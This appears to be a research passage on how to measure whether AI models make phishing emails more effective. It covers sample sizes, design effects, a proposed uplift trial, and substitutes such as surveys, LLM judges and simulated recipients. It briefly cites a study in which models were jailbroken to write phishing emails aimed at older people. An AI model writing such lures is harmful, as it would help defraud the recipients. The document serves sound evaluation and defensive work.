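With a human baseline of 10% and a margin of one percentage point, a trial needs about 14,000 recipients per arm (7.84 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0001). Few organisations have 28,000 employees to test. A margin of two points needs only about 3,500 per arm, but a model that was a fifth less effective could then count as equal. If the model's true click rate is one point higher than the human baseline, about 3,700 recipients per arm would be enough to rule out a one-point shortfall.

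Heiding and colleagues described their model as performing on par with experts, with a click rate of 54% for each. To show that the model was at most 10 percentage points worse, they would have needed about 390 people per arm.

A developer who wants to argue that a model adds little risk has to show that the model's click rate is at most slightly higher than the human one. With the same baseline and margin, this also takes about 14,000 recipients per arm. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, the interval ran from −0.1 to 2.5 points. With a one-point margin set in advance, that result would be enough to call GPT-4's emails non-inferior to the professional's, but not to claim that they were at most one point more effective. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as reassurance, developers would have an incentive to run small trials.

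### Why extra recipients can't replace extra lures

The calculations so far treat every recipient as a separate piece of evidence. That is right for comparing the particular emails in the trial, but not for comparing human and model writing in general, because everyone who receives the same lure is responding to the same text.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

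Here *m* is the number of recipients per lure, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in clicking that comes from differences between lures. The ICC is 0 if every lure has the same underlying click rate and 1 if each lure is clicked by either all of its recipients or none of them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs found in practice between 0 and 0.20.

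Even an ICC of 0.02 can greatly reduce a trial's effective sample size. If the average click rate is 10%, this ICC implies a standard deviation of about 4 points between the underlying rates of individual lures, so the rates in a typical set would range from about 2% to 18%. With 200 recipients per lure, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so 4,000 recipients provide only as much information as about 800 independent ones. Spreading the same 4,000 people over more lures recovers most of the lost sample size.

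| Lures in the arm | Recipients per lure | Design effect | What 4,000 recipients count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 21.0 | 190 |
| 20 | 200 | 5.0 | 800 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.8 | 2,250 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.2 | 3,390 |

However many people receive it, one lure counts as at most 1 ÷ ICC independent recipients, which is 50 at the intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.02 used here. Telling a 10% click rate from a 12% one takes 3,800 independent recipients per arm, and therefore at least 77 lures per arm. If a model writes a new email for each person while everyone in the human arm gets the same text, the model's arm provides far more evidence than the human arm, and adding recipients barely improves the comparison.

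Matching the themes lowers the ICC, because it removes the largest source of differences between lures. The counts that Bethany and colleagues published give an ICC of about 0.06 across all six emails, but only about 0.002 between emails on the same theme. The lower figure is very uncertain, because it is based on three pairs of emails and nearly all of it comes from the eclipse pair. Even with an ICC of 0.002, the design effect is about 4, because each email went to about 1,500 people. The 4,500 recipients in each arm would therefore count as about 1,100.

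Using more lures reduces the number of recipients a trial needs, but the lures take time to write and check. At an ICC of 0.02, a trial to distinguish a 10% click rate from 12% could use about 96 lures per arm with 200 recipients each, or about 171 with 40 each. Using 171 lures cuts the number of recipients per arm from about 19,000 to 6,800. At the pace of the researcher in Braunschweig, the 75 additional human lures would take about nine hours to write, which is worthwhile to spare 12,000 people in each arm.

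Planners have to guess the ICC before they have any data. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report it afterwards, and publishing the clicks for every lure would let others calculate it.

### Whether anyone has randomised the writers

The 100 hand-written lures in Braunschweig all came from one expert, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. An uplift trial therefore needs many writers.

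No published phishing trial appears to have randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model and then counted clicks by unwitting recipients. *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, one of the nearest attempts, randomised its 30 novices but counted no clicks. Those with AI completed 400% more tasks and took 57% less time. However, they had to rely entirely on AI tools while the other group had the open internet, so the study compared AI with the internet, whereas a real attacker could use both.

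In *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) studied many writers and real readers but no language model. They asked 105 people to write eight phishing emails each and gave every writer a randomly chosen example to start from. Another 340 people then sorted emails for a fictional office manager, and five of them judged each phishing email, excluding those the writer had changed too little. The researchers averaged these judgements into one score per writer, as an uplift trial should. The readers were playing a role, so the scores aren't click rates. But writers who started from different examples differed in how persuasive they were, so a trial should specify which templates the writers without a model may use.

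### What the guidance on human baselines adds

Other fields have more experience with such trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, many of them on biological risks. They distinguish the control condition, the comparison group inside a study, from a baseline, a reference point for comparing studies or years. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how far capabilities have risen.

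Phishing trials could easily miss a large total uplift if they compare each new model only with writers who have last year's free chatbot, because each trial may find only a small uplift. An arm with no model keeps the reference point fixed, but it becomes less realistic as more people use chatbots for everything they write. Researchers who want to know both the total effect and the effect of the newest model need three arms: no model, last year's free chatbot and the newest model.

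*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people produced a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. It also asks developers to report any important differences between the human test and the AI test, and to explain why if they have no human baseline. The standard covers benchmark tests and excludes randomised trials, but these requirements would suit a phishing trial equally well.

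The interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues also warned that people in the control group may secretly use a chatbot and that a company may update its model halfway through a trial. Their remedies include restricted laptops, a fixed version of the model, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their payment or facing another penalty.

### A possible uplift trial

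Suppose researchers want to know whether a current model helps novices write more effective lures. They expect novices to get clicks from 8% of recipients without the model and think a rise to 12% would matter. If each recipient's response is independent of the others, the formula gives about 880 recipients per arm. The table shows a plan that allows for writers of differing ability.

| Part of the plan | What the researchers fix in advance |
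|---|---|
| Writers | 120 adults with no experience of phishing or security testing, 60 per arm |
| Tools | Both arms have a search engine and the same templates; one also has a fixed version of the model |
| Lures | Five per writer, with 20 minutes for each |
| Recipients | 6,000 employees of one organisation, assigned at random, with ten for each lure |
| Primary outcome | Each writer's click rate over the 50 recipients assigned to them, after removing scanner clicks |
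| Main test | A comparison of the two arms' average writer, at a two-sided 5% significance level |

Each arm has 60 writers with 50 recipients each. If the ICC between recipients of the same writer is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 3,000 recipients in each arm are equivalent to about 870 independent recipients, which gives almost exactly 80% power. If the ICC is 0.02, the power is about 96%. The number of writers is realistic, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

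The researchers should ask writers about their experience with chatbots before assigning them, and balance that experience between the arms. All writers get the same public description of the organisation and the same list of forbidden topics, but they choose their own themes, so the result includes any help the model gives in choosing them. The writers never see recipients' names or addresses and cannot send anything themselves.

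The organisation's authorised security team screens all 600 lures without knowing which arm they came from, and sends the ones it approves. At five minutes each, the screening takes 50 hours. If the team rejects a lure as too distressing, the writer gets one chance to replace it. If a writer never produces a usable lure, the ten people assigned to it are counted as not clicking. Leaving them out would hide one way a model may help novices, by enabling them to finish a lure at all. The researchers should also report rejections by arm, because a model whose lures were rejected more often would otherwise just look less effective.

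The analysis has to compare writers because the researchers randomised writers. Naqvi and colleagues say that analysing a different unit from the one randomised invalidates the result. If analysts treated the 6,000 recipients as independent and the ICC was 0.05, they would find a statistically significant effect about 29% of the time even if the model made no difference.

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before the data exist, so that nobody can later switch to whichever outcome looks best. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned novices in a laboratory to use either language models or only the internet. The trial was registered before participants began, and the detailed analysis plan was registered later, but before the results were unblinded. A phishing trial could be over in a day, so it makes sense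 to register the trial and its analysis plan before the first lure goes out.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the company cancelled a lure that imitated a message from its chief executive because it had confused staff. In this trial, the security team could send two copies of every lure in the morning (1,200 messages in all) and the rest in the afternoon. It would halt the trial if delivery rates in the two arms differed by more than five percentage points, or if a lure led staff to disrupt real work, such as by cancelling a payment. The people who make this decision should not see the click rates by arm, because checking for significance five times during a trial and stopping as soon as it appears raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

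Even a successful trial of this size would measure the uplift only roughly. If the writers with the model got a click rate four percentage points higher, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 7 points at an ICC of 0.05. Halving the interval's width would take about 480 writers and 24,000 recipients.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that an uplift study should aim for a rich set of measurements at key points in the task and observe how people actually use the AI. This is persuasive for laboratory work, where participants are few and can fail at many steps. Clicks are much easier to count, so a phishing trial can reasonably be built around one main test. But keeping the writers' drafts and chat logs in secure storage would take little extra effort, and could show whether the model helped by suggesting themes, improving the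 wording or saving time.

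## What can be measured when a field trial is not allowed

The uplift trial outlined above needs an organisation that will let novices' lures reach 6,000 of its staff, and many would refuse. Staff councils can object, and security chiefs can pull out, as two did before IBM's trial. Some lures, such as those that name a recipient's real colleague, are also too intrusive to send to unwitting people. In these cases, researchers have to measure something other than employees' clicks. As tests become less like a real inbox, researchers can try more kinds of lure but learn less about how many people would fall for them.

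### Volunteers who know only part of the plan

The closest substitute for a field trial is to send simulated phishing emails to the real inboxes of people who have agreed to join a study described in general terms, and record who clicks. For *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) told 182 adults in Florida that the study was about how well people "understand themselves and others". Over 30 days, the researchers sent each participant 60 simulated phishing emails alongside the questionnaires they expected. At the end, the researchers explained the deception and let participants withdraw their data, but nobody did.

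A vague description like this gives people little reason to inspect their email more closely than usual. But volunteers may take an unfamiliar message for part of the study, as in the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, and people who join studies may differ from those who don't. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the difference by sending the same lures to volunteers and to unwitting employees.

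Volunteer trials can include a human-written arm, but *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* did not include one. Its 108 participants came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and each received one to three model-written emails. Twelve of the 268 emails (4.5%) drew a click, each from a different person, so 11% of participants clicked (95% interval about 6% to 18%).

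This result shows that some older people are vulnerable to such emails. It can't show uplift, because nobody knows how many would have clicked on lures written by a person. If ordinary spam had also drawn 12 clicks, the models would have given a criminal no advantage in clicks per message. Splitting the 268 emails evenly between human and model lures would have given the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one kind of lure was about three times as effective as the other.

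The trial can't rank the models either. Eight of the 12 clicks came from 91 emails written by Meta's models, but each developer's models wrote different emails, so differences in lure themes could explain the result.

### Real donations after an honest request

People who know they are in an experiment can still make choices that cost them money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a British firm that had collected for the charity for years. Participants had consented to the research, but the researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. After a text conversation that typically lasted 10 minutes, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

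People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group who chatted about something unrelated. People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The design would suit a phishing study well. Conversation partners were assigned at random, the human arm ran at the same time and consisted of professionals competing for prizes, and the outcome was real money. But the threefold advantage doesn't carry over to phishing, because most of it came from larger gifts, and a click either happens or doesn't. The closest equivalent to a click rate is the share of people who gave anything, which was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude (95% interval 2.6 to 9.5).

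A model can also write long replies almost instantly, which is an advantage in live conversation but not in a single phishing email, where no reader is waiting for the next reply. In earlier experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had been coached.

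The most important difference is that the canvassers and Claude were raising money for a real charity, whereas a phishing email works only if the reader misses a lie about who is writing and why. Some of the persuaders' claims were inaccurate, but the share that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This suggests that people are poor at noticing false facts in an argument, though they may be better at noticing when a sender is lying about who they are.

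About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In this respect, the experiment may understate the relevance to fraud, because phishing, unlike raising regular donations, requires persuading someone only once.

### Role-played inboxes

In a role-play study, participants handle a fictional person's email, as in Rajivan and Gonzalez's experiment. Researchers can show everyone the same messages, include lures they could never send to a workplace, and ask people about their choices. But participants have no accounts to lose and no other work to distract them. In many studies, researchers also tell them that the task is about phishing.

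*Vision*, a 2025 position paper by Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues, proposes making the setting more realistic with PhishyMailbox, free software that imitates a webmail inbox. It records when a participant opens a message, hovers over or clicks a link, or moves the message to a folder. Researchers can set a time limit, which might recreate some of the hurry of a working day. Every link leads to an error page, so the software can't measure whether a participant would have entered a password.

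Five researchers gave the software an average usability score of 85 out of 100. This shows that the software is easy to set up, but it doesn't show whether clicks in it predict clicks in a real inbox. Researchers could test this by loading it with lures that an organisation has already sent to its staff and comparing the click rates in the software with those from the staff's real inboxes.

The share of phishing emails in a test also matters, because people who see many of them have good reason to become suspicious of every message. In one rating experiment in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020), half of the 160 emails each person saw were phishing. The paper cites an estimate that one in 392 emails is phishing in ordinary life.

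Including legitimate emails at least makes it possible to separate suspicion from skill. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used a standard measure of how well someone tells the two kinds apart:

*d*′ = *z*(share of phishing emails called suspicious) − *z*(share of safe emails called suspicious)

Here *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags 80% of phishing emails and 40% of safe ones has a *d*′ of about 1.1, as does someone who flags 60% and 20%. The first person catches more phishing only because they are more suspicious of all emails. In a study without safe emails, that person would wrongly appear more skilled.

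### How well ratings predict clicks

Asking people how convincing or suspicious a lure looks takes less work than building an inbox. Hakim and colleagues could check such ratings against behaviour because a field experiment had already sent 84 of their emails to 158 people who weren't expecting phishing. Each person received 21 emails, so about 40 people received each email. Later, 97 students at the University of Arizona rated emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

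The emails rated less suspicious had drawn more clicks, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (*p* = 0.048), where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If ratings and click rates follow a roughly normal pattern, the less suspicious of two emails would have the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The real relationship is probably stronger, because 40 recipients give only a rough estimate of an email's click rate. An email that would fool 5% of people has about a one in eight chance of getting no clicks from 40 of them. In the field experiment, 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks. Hakim and colleagues call the effect relatively small and say it needs replication. All the emails predate modern chatbots, so the study can't show whether ratings predict clicks equally well for human-written and model-written emails.

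Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested whether ratings can identify vulnerable people. After the 30 days of simulated phishing in their own inboxes, 182 volunteers rated 40 emails, half phishing and half safe. Their field scores ranged from 0 to 3, with one point each for opening a lure, clicking a link or submitting information at least once. Volunteers who were better at telling phishing from safe emails tended to have lower field scores, but the correlation was −0.21, so the rating test accounted for only about 4% of the variation in field scores. But the rating test did detect the same difference between age groups as the field test, with older people doing worse on both.

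Expert ratings also predict the click rates of groups of lures better than they predict whether an individual will click. At the company where Rozema and Davis ran their experiment, the lures that security staff rated as hard had about twice the click rate of the easy ones, but difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. Both can be true because most recipients may still ignore a lure that has twice the click rate of another.

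The order in which people see lures can also affect their ratings. Hakim and colleagues found that an email looked slightly less suspicious when it followed a very suspicious one. This effect would exaggerate the difference between crude human-written lures and polished model-written ones if the two alternated, but randomising the order prevents that.

### What people say they would do

Some studies ask people what they would do with a message. *Engineered Persuasion* surveyed 180 American workers this way, varying how much GPT-4o knew about them. It used a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers and projects to workplaces. The researchers finished collecting the 1,436 usable responses in May 2025 and published the results in September 2026.

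| Information given to the model | Average convincingness, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The differences between the top and bottom rows in convincingness and in opening the link are both unlikely to be due to chance. Personal details may also have made people less likely to report the message. Among responses in which people would not open the link, the share in which they would report the message fell from 37% with the least information to 28% with the most.

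But participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, and they had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. They couldn't choose to ignore the message, which is what most people do with a test lure. In the university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed, recipients neither clicked nor reported over 80% of the time. The survey also had no legitimate emails, so a convincingness score of 64 can't show whether the lures seemed as believable as real work messages.

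The survey recorded reasons for people's reactions, which click logs from a field trial would not have revealed. Of 62 comments about how a message arrived, 58 were negative, often because people would have expected such a request by phone or in Microsoft Teams.

Such explanations can still mislead when every answer comes from the same overall impression. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people tended to find model-written emails less suspicious when they rated them as more personalised (correlation −0.49). Personal details may have reduced suspicion, or people may have rated emails they found believable more favourably on every question. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about their donation experiment, in which participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them.

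### Language models as judges and recipients

A language model can replace human raters and score thousands of lures without exposing anyone to them. In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests, a judge model scored spear-phishing attempts in 250 test cases for each model tested. It rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2-72b-instruct as significantly more successful than the largest Llama 3 model. All these models are now far behind the best available ones.

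Meta compared the judge's scores with those of four people who rated a small sample without knowing which model had produced each attempt. The correlation was 0.89, so the judge was a good substitute for those raters. But the raters were not recipients, and a judge that agrees closely with people's ratings may still predict clicks poorly.

Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation *a* with human ratings, and those ratings have a correlation *b* with clicks. The correlation between the judge's scores and clicks must then lie within this range:

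*a* × *b* ± √[(1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²)]

If *a* is Meta's 0.89 and *b* is 0.22, the strength of the relationship that Hakim and colleagues found, the correlation between the judge's scores and clicks could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.64. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different studies. Still, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.89 with human ratings could give higher scores to emails that got fewer clicks.

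A model can also play the recipient. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes an earlier method that gave GPT-4 different personality traits to imitate how people react to phishing. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), models played employees of the energy company Enron. Each model received a persona, recent emails and past messages from the sender, and had to choose whether to mark a new email as phishing, ignore it, download its attachment or click its link.

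The instructions also told the models to take particular care to avoid phishing and warned that the sender's account might be compromised. Few employees get such a warning before each email. Removing it might well change the simulated click rate, even with the same lures.

The six emails in Bethany and colleagues' university trial offer a simple first check for simulated recipients. Real employees clicked on the supervisor's request written by a professional nearly five times as often as on the job offer. A simulation that can't rank these two lures correctly would be a poor guide to new ones. Passing this check would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the model might have seen the published results in training. An organisation's unpublished results would make a better test.

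### When a substitute is enough

A substitute for a field trial is enough for ranking models or tracking change over time, but not for stating a success rate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people said they would open the link in 36.9% of the model's messages. In Braunschweig, people clicked on 10.4% of the model's personalised lures that were delivered. This roughly 3.5-fold gap can't be used to convert other survey results into click rates, because the two studies used different people, models and lures.

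Even ranking the models requires many lures from each, because ratings are poor at predicting which of two emails will get more clicks. The models should write on the same themes with the same information about recipients, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote each lure. If a language model is the judge, its version and instructions must stay the same.

Researchers can track change over several years by including the same old lures in every round of ratings. Suppose human raters give lures from last year's model an average of 58 out of 100 for convincingness and lures from this year's model 66, while their average for the old lures rises from 50 to 55. Five of the eight points probably come from a change in the raters, leaving an improvement of about three points. If the old lures have known field click rates, researchers can check whether the ratings still rank them in the same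 order as the click rates.

Ranking a model against human writers is riskier than ranking two versions of the same model. If raters or judges prefer polished prose more than real recipients do, they will overrate the model's lures, and testing more lures won't correct this. A developer could reasonably use such a comparison to decide whether a new model needs a field trial. To say how many people the model's lures would fool, or how much better they work than human-written ones, the developer would need clicks from people who didn't know they were being tested.
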